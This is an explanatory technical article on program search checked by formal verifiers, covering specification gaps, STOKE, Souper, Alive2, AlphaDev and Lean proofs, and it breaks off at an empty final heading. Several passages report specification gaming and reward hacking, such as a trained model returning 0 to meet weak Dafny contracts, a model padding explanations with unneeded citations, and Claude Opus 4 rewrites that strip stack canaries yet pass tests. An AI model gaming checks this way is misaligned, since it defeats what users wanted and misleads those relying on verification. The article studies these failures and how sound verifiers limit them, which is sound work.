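# Search Checked by a Verifier: Superoptimizers, AlphaDev and Formal Theorem Proving

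## Search, verifiers and the specification gap

Computers can find programs and mathematical proofs by trying enormous numbers of candidates. Some of the strongest systems split this work between two programs. A search generates candidates by random change, by trying possibilities in order, or with a trained neural network, and keeps those that score well. A separate verifier accepts or rejects each candidate against a specification, a formal statement of the requirements. STOKE searches this way for faster machine code, AlphaDev for shorter sorting routines, and AlphaProof for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics step by step.

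Checking a search with a verifier is attractive because nobody has to trust the search, or even understand it. A neural network may produce nonsense 999 times in a thousand without doing harm, so long as the verifier rejects the nonsense. People often also hope that sufficiently rigorous checking will prevent a machine from getting its reward by cheating. Whether it does depends on the specification gap, the distance between what people want and what the formal objective rewards.

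### A list of zeros

Suppose someone sets up a search for a program that sorts lists of whole numbers. The objective is sorted output, meaning that no number in the result is smaller than the one before it. Given 9, 4, 6, the program should return 4, 6, 9, but a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 0, 0 also meets the objective. That program is shorter and faster than any real sorting routine, so a search that starts with simple candidates will probably find it first.

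GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it and favouring those that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. The "repaired" program returned an empty list every time, which satisfied the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

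The fix is to require that the output also contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) gives exactly this contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The output must be sorted, and its multiset (its elements, counting repeats but ignoring order) must equal that of the input. An output of all zeros now fails unless the input was all zeros. The contract permits exactly one output for each input, because two sorted lists with the same multiset must be identical. Both begin with the smallest element, and once it is removed from each, the same argument applies to what remains.

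The extra clause is harder to prove. In *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015), groups of students had to verify sorting routines they had written. Every group whose specifications were consistent could prove that the output was sorted, but they had the most trouble proving that it was a rearrangement of the input. This difficulty makes it tempting to leave the clause out, even though it is the one that rules out the zeros.

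What the zeros program does is usually called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The wording of the objective matters more as the search improves. Krakovna and colleagues write that a poor search may miss such a loophole and settle on something closer to what the designer meant, while a very good one may find it.

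### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a candidate that violates the specification, and complete if it accepts every candidate that satisfies it. Meyer gives essentially these definitions in *Soundness and Completeness* and stresses that both properties are relative, since people must first decide what counts as a violation. For example, if the specification requires only sorted output, a verifier can accept a program that outputs only zeros and still be sound.

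Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that still accepts something useful. For sufficiently interesting questions about programs, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is always both sound and complete, and Meyer advises sacrificing some completeness. The sacrifice leads to false alarms. Programmers soon abandon a tool that keeps raising them, but an automated search just generates another candidate when a correct one is rejected.

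A little algebra shows how lopsided the trade is. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The search draws N independent candidates and submits one at random from those accepted. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer is

[τp / (τp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − τp − f(1 − p))^N].

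The right-hand bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The left-hand bracket is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It does not depend on N, so more computing cannot raise the chance of success above it.

A search can succeed even if its verifier rejects most correct candidates, as long as the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong one. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is correct. With a sound verifier that rejects nine out of ten correct candidates, the chance of success is above 99% after 5,000 candidates. With a verifier that accepts every correct candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones, the chance of success is capped at about 50% however many candidates are tried.

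Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same asymmetry in practice. They let language models retry programming problems until a solution passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran the passing solutions through a much larger hidden set. Weaker models' solutions failed the larger set more often, and for some models even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by a stronger one. In their account, a proof checker avoids this limit because it never accepts an incorrect proof. They allow that false rejections could make retrying useless in one case, where a verifier rejects every correct solution to a problem, but they leave open whether this happens in practice.

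Combining unsound verifiers is a poor substitute for a sound one. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Training makes the problem worse, because the formula treats f as fixed, while a model trained on a verifier's verdicts drifts towards whatever the verifier accepts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training on an exact reward with training on deliberately degraded ones, in tasks where a model must apply a written policy and explain its decision. Under one verifier that accepted too much, models learned to add unnecessary citations to their explanations. True reward was lower than with exact-reward training in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most.

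### Samples, exhaustive tests and proofs

How a verifier checks a candidate largely determines whether it can be sound. The most common method is to run the candidate on some sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 million billion, and trying them all at a few tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the pairs and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

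The claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is too strong as a general statement. If the inputs that matter are few enough to run, testing every one of them is a proof, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. AlphaDev's sorting routines are good candidates for this because they handle only a few elements at a time. One can also divide an infinite set of inputs into classes, prove that a program that is right on one member of a class is right on all of them, and test one member from each. The 1975 paper *Toward a theory of test data selection* contains a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Applying the theorem still requires a proof, however, because one must show that the given test is reliable.

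A proof in the ordinary sense is based on the program's structure. Insertion sort, for instance, takes the elements one at a time and inserts each into its place among those before it. The proof uses a statement about the loop, that after i elements the first i positions are in order and the list still holds its original elements. This statement is true before the loop begins, and each step preserves it. When i reaches the length of the list, the statement is the same as the sorting contract. The proof therefore covers lists of every length.

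People have mostly tested programs rather than proving them correct because proofs take so much work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) reports that seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, had 8,700 lines of code as of 2009, and that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann expects language models to make such proofs take little effort, and argues that it does not matter here if the models make things up, since the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

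### Where an accepted candidate can still disappoint

Passing a verifier means conforming to a specification, which is less than being what someone wanted. The difference can enter in four places.

Most obviously, the specification may omit or misstate something. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small language model to complete Dafny programs, with rewards based mainly on the verifier's verdict. Average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1. Tan then read the model's answers to five of those tasks. One contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The model had not tampered with the contracts (the reward for that was zero), and Dafny had made no mistake.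 Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the gain came from programs like these. When Tan filtered out weak, leaky and trivial tasks and trained again, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247, although the new mix of problems was also harder.

The problem can get worse if the model also writes the specification, because it can write a clause such as "ensures true", which every program satisfies. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a training method that gives such empty clauses no reward, because otherwise a model may learn to prefer them to serious attempts that fail. No further program can determine whether a specification is the right one, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) states that the user is the only authority on that question.

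The verifier may also accept what it should reject, because verifiers are software and have bugs. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, showed that Lean's kernel, the small part that checks each finished proof, could be led to accept a proof that 0 = 1. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a mismatch outside the kernel, between Lean's logic and its compiled code, to get a bogus proof marked as checked, though Lean listed the extra assumption involved. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an acceptance to mean what it should.

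The verifier may also leave part of the objective unchecked, usually speed. The sorting contract doesn't specify running time, so insertion sort satisfies it as well as any faster method, even though it takes roughly four times as long on a typical list when the list doubles in length. STOKE and AlphaDev are meant to find fast or short code, so each combines a check on the answers with a measurement or estimate of speed or length. One of the main theorems about lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Taken alone, this theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so it would also hold for a "compressor" that left its input unchanged.

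Lastly, a program may be used under conditions that differ from those its specification models. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI agent that put lean-zip through more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed an unverified file parser and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program runs and which the proofs assume is correct. *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) had reported the same pattern in software that runs across several machines. Of the 16 bugs it reported, two were in specifications, and by far the largest group came from false assumptions about the components around the verified code. Faria (2017) pointed out in a mailing-list reply that Fonseca's team had found no bugs in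 the verified protocols themselves after more than eight months of looking.

### The claim that a sound verifier cannot be gamed

Kleppmann writes that the proof checker's small size makes it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" it, but he acknowledges that the challenge then moves to defining the specification. The strong claim that a search with a sound verifier cannot be gamed leaves out this challenge.

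Three sets make the claim precise: A, the candidates that the verifier accepts; S, those that satisfy the specification; and W, those that people would be content with. Soundness means that A lies inside S, and freedom from gaming would mean that A lies inside W. Soundness therefore guarantees freedom from gaming if S lies inside W, meaning that every way of satisfying the specification is acceptable to the people who wrote it. This is true of sorting whole numbers if only the output matters, but not if speed matters too.

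The claim has a narrow reading and a broad one. The narrow reading is that no search, however strong, can get a candidate accepted if it violates the specification. This is true by definition when the verifier is sound, and it is a much stronger guarantee than sample tests can offer, but it is an open question whether the verifiers people actually use are sound. The broad reading is that no accepted candidate defeats the purpose of the search. Tan's program that returns 0 is a counterexample, so this is false as a universal claim. It is still unclear how much of W a good specification can capture, and for which goals.

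## Program equivalence: STOKE and other superoptimizers

Working software is a good source of specifications. A superoptimizer takes existing code as its specification and searches for the fastest or shortest code with the same behaviour. The verifier is an equivalence checker, which tries to prove that two programs give the same results on every permitted input.

### Massalin's exhaustive search

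The idea goes back to Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987), which describes a search for the shortest machine code on Motorola's 68020 processor. The program generated every one-instruction sequence from a chosen subset of the processor's instructions, then every two-instruction sequence, and so on, until one matched the original.

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer derived Boolean formulas for the outputs of the original program and each candidate and compared them, which amounts to a proof. It tested about 40 candidates a second and could find programs of up to three instructions in reasonable time. Massalin then ran the candidates on hand-picked inputs instead. This raised the speed to 50,000 candidates a second, and the search reached programs of 12 instructions in several hours.

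A good example is signum, a function that returns 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether its input x is positive, zero or negative. Sun's C compiler turned it into nine instructions, and clever programmers can do it in six. The superoptimizer found four, with no jumps:

1. Double x, which moves its sign bit into the carry, a one-bit flag that arithmetic instructions set.
2. Subtract a second register and the carry from that same register. This leaves −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
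3. Negate the doubled x, which sets the carry unless x was 0.
4. Double the second register and add the carry.

The last step gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x, and 0 + 0 = 0 for x = 0.

Massalin tested candidates for signum on −1000, 0 and 456, then on every number from −1024 to 1024. That is 2,049 of about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so passing does not prove a program correct on the rest. Massalin also read the surviving programs by hand and had not found a wrong one. One likely reason is that the search tried short programs first. A program that handled the 2,049 inputs as special cases would usually be much longer than one that computed signum.

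### STOKE's cost function and random search

Exhaustive search becomes hopeless as programs get longer, and Massalin had to restrict it to between 10 and 15 kinds of instruction. Modern x86 processors have nearly 400. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying everything. Their system, STOKE, takes a stretch of x86 code without loops, called the target T, and makes random changes to a candidate rewrite R in search of a low cost:

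c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T).

The first term measures how far the rewrite's behaviour is from the target's, and is zero only if the two are equal. The second estimates speed by adding up the typical delays of the rewrite's instructions and subtracting the same sum for the target, so a faster rewrite gets a lower, better score. (The 2012 preprint reverses this subtraction, which would favour slow code.) The sum is only a rough guide to real running time, so STOKE times the best candidates at the end.

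A rewrite has 50 slots, any of which may be empty. At each step STOKE makes one of four changes. It can replace an instruction's operation with a similar one, replace one of its operands, swap two instructions, or replace a whole instruction with a random one or an empty slot. It then has to decide whether to keep the new rewrite, R*. The method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits rewrites with probability

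p(R; T) = (1/Z) exp(−β c(R; T)),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β sets how strongly the search prefers low costs. Z is far too expensive to compute, but it cancels when one probability is divided by another. What remains depends only on Δ, the new rewrite's cost minus the old one's, and STOKE accepts the change with probability

min(1, exp(−βΔ)).

The preprint's acceptance formula has a ratio of the two costs in the exponent, but its formula for p implies a difference. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. With β = 0.1, it accepts a change that raises the cost by 10 about 37% of the time, and one that raises it by 50 less than 1% of the time. Accepting some of these increases lets the search escape local minima.

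### Why STOKE tests first and proves last

STOKE does not call its equivalence checker at every step because the checker performs well below 100 validations a second, and a random search needs to try far more candidates than that. The checker also returns only yes or no, which doesn't show whether a wrong candidate is getting closer to a correct one.

STOKE therefore runs each candidate on test inputs, 32 by default, and counts the output bits that differ from the target's. It adds penalties for crashes and for reading undefined data. Schkufza and colleagues measured just under 500,000 test runs a second, enough to run about 15,000 candidates on all 32 inputs. Most candidates need fewer tests because STOKE draws the random number u for its acceptance decision before testing, which fixes the highest cost it can accept at c(R; T) − ln(u)/β. It stops testing a candidate once its running cost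 passes that limit. Only a candidate with no wrong bits on any test goes to the equivalence checker.

Counting wrong bits is a proxy, and the first version was too strict. Suppose the target leaves 1111 in one register, while a candidate leaves 0000 there and 1111 in another. The candidate has computed the right value but put it in the wrong register, and the strict count gives it the worst possible score. Schkufza and colleagues changed the count to use the best-matching register, with a small penalty if it is the wrong one. In one test, a search using the new score found a correct program in the time a search using the strict score took to do slightly better than pure random search.

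The improved score can still favor a trivial wrong answer, like the list of zeros. One benchmark asks for the next power of two above a number. Powers of two have a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns 0 is wrong by just one bit on each test and scores very well. STOKE could not build a correct program from scratch for three of the 25 benchmarks, this one and two others where a simple wrong answer was also one bit away. The program that returns 0 was still rejected before it reached the equivalence checker, because one wrong bit is enough to fail a test. For all three benchmarks, STOKE did find fast code when it started from the target and improved it.

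When a candidate passes every test, the checker translates the candidate and the original program into formulas about strings of bits. It then uses a solver to look for a starting state from which the two programs give different results. If none exists, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns the state it found, and STOKE adds it to the tests. For example, a candidate for signum might be right on every test but wrong on −2,147,483,648, the most negative 32-bit number. The solver would return that number, and later candidates with the same mistake would fail a quick test before reaching the slower proof.

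Schkufza and colleagues do not report how many candidates pass the tests and then fail the proof. They say only that the number of failures needed to build a reliable set of tests is "quite low".

### Montgomery multiplication

STOKE's best-known result is for a routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The routine is the core of Montgomery multiplication, a method for arithmetic with very large numbers. It computes xy + a + b, where all four numbers have 64 bits and x arrives as two 32-bit halves. The result always fits in 128 bits, because its largest possible value is

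(2^64 − 1)² + 2(2^64 − 1) = 2^128 − 1.

The compiler gcc, at its -O3 optimization setting, produces code that follows the school method for long multiplication. It splits x and y into upper halves x₁, y₁ and lower halves x₀, y₀, and does four multiplications:

xy = x₁y₁ · 2^64 + (x₁y₀ + x₀y₁) · 2^32 + x₀y₀.

But x86 processors have one instruction that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and puts the 128-bit product in two registers. STOKE's version joins the halves of x, uses that instruction once, and adds a and b with their carries. Schkufza and colleagues report that this version has 11 instructions, is 16 lines shorter than gcc's code, and runs 1.6 times faster. It is also slightly faster than the assembly code that experts wrote by hand for OpenSSL.

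STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimized compiler output. No series of small improvements leads from code like that to the new version, because almost every program in between is wrong. STOKE therefore splits the search into two phases. The first starts from random instructions and looks only for correct programs, however slow. The second tries to speed up those programs and the original, and may pass through incorrect ones.

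The equivalence checker proved that the new code matches the original. Schkufza and colleagues believe the new code is also the fastest possible, but the checker did not prove this, and a random search can't.

### What "equivalent" covers

STOKE defines two pieces of code as equivalent if they always produce the same live outputs from the same live inputs. A live output is a register or memory location that the surrounding program will use later. The rewritten code may leave any value in other registers and memory locations. *EquiBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses pairs of programs from a superoptimizer, also counts only differences in the specified output registers.

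The definition also puts no requirement on cases where the original program misbehaves, for instance by reading memory it isn't allowed to access. The proof applies to a model of the processor, in which somebody has written a formula for what each instruction does. If a formula is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real chip.

STOKE's checker simplifies the model further so that proofs finish in a reasonable time. It treats 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown functions, assuming only that the same inputs give the same outputs. Anything that holds for every such function also holds for real multiplication and division, so this can cause false rejections but no false acceptances. But the assumption is too weak to prove that four small multiplications add up to one large one. A later version of STOKE adds a few axioms about multiplication, which become part of the trusted base.

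Simplifying memory is riskier. The checker assumes code refers to the stack, where a function keeps its temporary data, only by fixed distances from a pointer. This lets it treat each stack location as a named variable. If some code reached the same location another way, the checker could accept a wrong rewrite.

The definition doesn't include running time, which can matter for security. A program that checks a password guess can either stop at the first wrong character or compare every character. Both versions return the same answer, but an attacker who times the first can learn how many characters were right and guess the password one character at a time. An equivalence checker would accept either version as a replacement for the other, and a search for speed would select the first, which leaks information about the password.

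Cryptographic routines handle secret keys, so programmers often try to make their running time independent of the data. In the Montgomery example, gcc's code contains a jump that depends on the numbers being multiplied, and STOKE's has no jumps. STOKE's version may therefore leak less than gcc's, but only by luck, because nothing in the cost function would have stopped STOKE from adding such a jump.

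### Accepting less than exact equality

Exact equality can be stricter than people need. Floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions and very large numbers, keep a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A rewrite that reorders a sum can therefore fail an equality check, even if the error is too small to matter for the program's purpose.

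One extension of STOKE accepts programs whose floating-point results differ from the original's by no more than a chosen error. It produced versions of Intel's handwritten numerical routines that ran up to six times faster, and it made some whole applications over 30% faster. Solvers could not handle most of these programs, so the extension runs a second search for the input with the largest error. This search may miss the worst case, so it tests whether the error stays within the limit but doesn't prove it.

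Another option is to require equality only under a stated condition. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, describe how to do this with a proof. Let f be the original function, g a faster one and P the condition. The proof has to show that

for all x, if P(x) then f(x) = g(x).

A function that uses g when P(x) is true and f otherwise equals f on every input, but it has to check P each time, which can take more time than g saves. For example, binary search finds an item in a sorted list quickly, but checking that the list is sorted takes about as long as looking through it item by item. If the rest of the program guarantees that the list is sorted, it can use binary search without the check, but the result is then only as reliable as that guarantee.

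A person has to choose the error bound for one relaxation and the condition for the other. Ye and colleagues warn that a relation looser than equality is a partial specification, so a rewrite may drop behaviour that other code relies on.

### Souper and Alive2

LLVM is a collection of compiler tools used for C, C++, Rust and many other languages. It translates programs into an intermediate language, improves them there, and then produces machine code. Souper is a superoptimizer for this intermediate language. According to *PrediPrune* (2025), Souper picks out each instruction that returns an integer, along with the instructions it depends on, and generates up to several hundred possible replacements. A solver checks each one by proof, and Souper keeps a valid replacement if its estimated running time is lower than the original's.

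Souper also uses facts about the surrounding program. In an example from *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020), the code tests whether a number differs from zero when its range excludes zero, so Souper replaces the test with "true". *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) describes how Souper collects such facts from the branches a program must have taken to reach the code. *Souper* (2017) reports that the tool found many optimizations that LLVM lacked, and that developers added some of them to LLVM by hand.

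Alive2 checks the changes LLVM itself makes to code. It tests for refinement, a one-way version of equivalence, because compilers often change a program's meaning in allowed ways, as Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*. Wherever the old code returns a well-defined value, the new code must return the same one. If the old code does something undefined, such as divide by zero, the new code may do anything. Between these cases is "poison", a marker for a meaningless result. The new code may replace poison with any value but must not introduce it where the old code returned a well-defined value.

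*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an incorrect LLVM optimization. The original code added four 8-bit numbers in order, a + b + c + d, under a rule that an overflow produces poison. LLVM's faster version computed a + c and b + d at the same time, then added the two sums. With the inputs 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original stays within the range −128 to 127 and returns 0. The new version computes 100 + 100 = 200, which overflows, so the result is poison.

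The bug came from LLVM's own tests. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from those tests and found 121 apparent violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests meant to fail. They reported 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 by publication. LLVM almost always passes these tests, but many of them only compare the compiler's output with expected text, which can itself be wrong.

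Alive2 is not sound in the sense used here. For example, it checks loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss a mistake that appears later. When Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 known bugs, it missed seven. They had designed it to avoid false alarms, a priority better suited to a tool whose reports people must read than to one that checks a search. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these gaps with Trivet, a system in which a language model writes a proof or proposes a counterexample and Lean's kernel checks the result. Trivet settled 147 of 148 cases, including ten valid ones on which Alive2 had run out of time.

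### Language models as superoptimizers

Language models can propose much larger changes than a random search. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained one to rewrite machine code that gcc had already optimized at -O3. Existing equivalence checkers could not handle these programs, which averaged 130 lines and could contain loops, so SuperCoder checked the rewrites by running tests. During training, a rewrite received no reward if it failed any test, and otherwise a reward equal to its speedup. Training raised the share of programs that passed every test from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup over gcc from 1.10 to 1.46 times.

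The 95.0% that Wei and colleagues call "correctness" is a pass rate on tests that exercised 87.3% of the programs' branches on average. They also looked at how another model, Claude Opus 4, had made programs faster, and found that some of its rewrites removed stack canaries and still passed every test. A canary is a value that a program stores on the stack and checks before a function returns, to detect an attacker who has overwritten the memory around it. Removing the check saves time, and it doesn't change the output on ordinary inputs because the check never fails on them. A proof of equivalence that ignored undefined behaviour could also allow this change, because the canary only matters after undefined behaviour has occurred.

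Tests are particularly weak when a capable model is optimizing against them. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the graphics-processor programs that had passed an optimization system's checks. STOKE's report of few failed validations is more encouraging, but STOKE worked on short programs and could turn each failure into a new test.

Other systems require a proof. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), a language model suggests changes to LLVM code, Alive2 checks them, and the model tries again after a failure. The result was reliable but did not beat Wyvern, an existing optimizer, on speed. The proof requirement also made the model more conservative.

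Ye and colleagues had an AI agent write both a faster program and a Lean proof that it equals the original. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and improved 156 of 189 small functions. One function finds the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest sequence of rising numbers you can get by deleting items from the list. The original tried both keeping and skipping each number, which can mean 2^n combinations for a list of n numbers. The agent's version stores intermediate answers in a table and takes about n² steps, which made it over 4,000 times faster. The proof had to show that each lookup in the table gives the same answer as the original's repeated search. The median speedup across functions was only about 12%.

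The agents also worked on 17 real applications, which other agents had translated into Lean from C, C++, Go or Rust. Optimization made the Lean versions about 12% faster on average, with a proof for every changed function. These proofs don't cover the translation, which the team checked by testing. Across a larger set of 40 translated applications, the Lean versions passed about 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The optimized applications were still about seven times slower than the originals, so the agents have yet to show a practical gain for the software people use.

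### Why an existing program is a good specification

Most specifications leave something out. The Dafny contract that required only a non-negative result allowed a program that always returned 0. When the specification is an existing program, a program that always returns 0 is correct only if the existing one does the same. The new program must match the old one's output for every permitted input, including inputs nobody thought about beforehand.

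Ye and colleagues also point out practical advantages of using a reference program as the specification. Nobody has to write a separate specification, which is difficult even for experts. People can run the program to see what it does, and it stays the same whatever new algorithm the search tries. It doesn't have to be fast. Somebody who wants a fast sorting routine could write insertion sort, check that simple program carefully, and let a search look for a faster equivalent.

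If the old program has a bug, a perfect equivalence checker will accept the new program only if it has the same bug. The old program's meaning may also be unclear. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible readings of how one LLVM instruction should treat poison values, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. The disagreement had caused real programs to compile incorrectly, and the developers had to agree on a meaning before anyone could say which optimizations were right.

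## Exhaustive testing as proof: AlphaDev's sorting routines

STOKE needs an equivalence checker because it can't run a program on every possible input. But for very short sorting routines, a few dozen well-chosen test runs can prove that the routine is correct. AlphaDev, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for such routines, which sort three, four or five elements. They matter because programs that sort long lists usually split them into short pieces, then call a small routine on each.

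### A game of adding instructions

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a single-player game. The program starts empty, and each move adds one machine instruction to the end. An instruction can copy a value between memory and a register, compare two registers, or copy a value only if the latest comparison had a particular result. After every move, the game runs the program so far on a fixed set of inputs. The player receives the program and the resulting contents of the registers and memory.

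The reward depends on correctness and speed. For correctness, the game compares the program's outputs with the right answers, so a program that returns only zeros scores badly. For speed, it either subtracts a penalty for each added instruction or uses the program's measured running time. The game ends after a limited number of moves.

AlphaDev plays with a method adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. A neural network takes the current position and outputs a probability for each possible next instruction and an estimate of the eventual reward. A tree search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. It starts with the instructions the network gives high probabilities, also tries some it has rarely visited, and gradually shifts towards those with the best estimated results. AlphaDev then picks an instruction at random, with those the search visited most being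 more likely. Training adjusts the network's probabilities to match the visit counts, so the next search starts with better probabilities.

This guidance greatly reduces the number of programs AlphaDev has to try. It explored at most 12 million programs on the sorting tasks, while a random search modelled on STOKE explored up to 31 trillion using at least as much computation.

The routines AlphaDev had to beat were sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which takes two values and puts the smaller one first. On an x86 processor, a comparator usually takes four instructions: one to save a copy of a value, one to compare, and two conditional moves. Each element also has to be loaded from memory and stored again, so a network with c comparators for n elements takes

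4c + 2n

instructions. The best network for three elements has three comparators and therefore 18 instructions, and the one for five elements has nine comparators and 46 instructions. AlphaDev found routines with 17 and 42. For four elements it only matched the network's 28.

### The swap move

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three elements, A, B and C, is the standard network with one instruction missing. The first comparator puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C. The second moves the larger of A and C to the end and leaves X = min(A, C). The last comparator puts X and B in order. Normally it would save a copy of X first, because one of its conditional moves overwrites X before the other has used it.

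AlphaDev's routine skips the copy and uses A, which is still in another register. It compares A with B:

- If A ≤ B, then A ≤ B ≤ C, so X equals A and the old value is the right one.
- If A > B, then A and C are both at least as large as B. The smallest element is B, and the routine puts B first whatever the register held before.

Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move. It computes the first output as min(A, B) instead of the network's min(A, B, C), which gives the same result only because an earlier step guarantees B ≤ C. Without that guarantee, the shortened steps can lose a value. For example, given A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, they return 2, 3, 2, losing the 1. A programmer who reviewed only those few instructions would have good reason to call them a bug. Testing the whole routine avoids this false alarm because the earlier step always runs too.

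Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, showed that AlphaDev's savings for up to eight elements follow one pattern. A comparator can skip its copy instruction if some register already holds the right value in every case where the copy would matter. They wrote a program that uses a solver to check each comparator in turn for such a register. For seven elements, it found a routine with 74 instructions, two fewer than AlphaDev's. For five elements, its routine had 43, one more than AlphaDev's, because it didn't try reusing the registers into which the inputs were first loaded. It also worked on networks for up to 128 elements.

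### Why thirteen inputs are enough

Three 32-bit numbers can form 2^96 different inputs, about 79 billion billion billion. But if a program only copies and compares values, its behavior depends only on their relative order.

This is because the program moves elements in the same way on any two inputs with the same pattern, such as 5, 9, 5 and 1, 2, 1. At the start, each place holds corresponding elements in the two runs, and copying preserves this match. A comparison gives the same result in both runs because the elements are in the same relative order, so a conditional move happens in both or in neither. The elements therefore still match at the end, and if the program sorts one input correctly, it also sorts the other correctly.

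It is enough to test one input for each pattern. Three elements have 13 patterns: six in which all the elements differ, six in which exactly two are equal, and one in which all three are equal. For N elements the number is

Σ S(N, k) k!, for k from 1 to N,

where S(N, k) counts the ways to divide the elements into k groups of equals, and k! counts the ways to put those groups in order. For four elements this gives 1 + 14 + 36 + 24 = 75.

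| Elements | Instructions in network | Instructions in AlphaDev's routine | Inputs of zeros and ones | Orderings without ties | Orderings with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 16 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 32 | 120 | 541 |
| 6 | 60 | 57 | 64 | 720 | 4,683 |
| 7 | 78 | 76 | 128 | 5,040 | 47,293 |
| 8 | 92 | 91 | 256 | 40,320 | 545,835 |

For the smaller routines, Mankowitz and colleagues tested candidates during the search on every possible ordering of the inputs, including those with ties. This test is a sound and complete verifier for such programs. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the programs have no loops and can treat only a few kinds of input differently.

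The argument holds only if the program never reads a register before writing to it, which AlphaDev's rules forbid, and never compares an element with a constant. A program that checks whether an element equals 1,000,003 might pass all 13 tests and still fail on inputs containing that number.

The comparisons must also use the order that people want. One example is the dispute over whether AlphaDev's routine is the shortest. Mankowitz and colleagues reported a brute-force proof that no program for three elements has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023) responded in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* with a 14-instruction program that contains a loop and a 15-instruction program without jumps. Both use kinds of instructions that AlphaDev's routines don't, so 17 can be the minimum only for a restricted instruction set.

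Neri's 15-instruction program takes signed integers, but it reads the result of each comparison from the carry flag. x86 processors set that flag as if both numbers were unsigned, so −1 counts as 4,294,967,295. A hand trace of the printed code, done for this reference, gives 1, 2, −1 for the input −1, 1, 2. The program passes all 13 patterns when the test numbers are 1, 2 and 3. Those tests prove that it sorts unsigned numbers, which is a different specification from sorting signed ones.

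### Why zeros and ones are not enough

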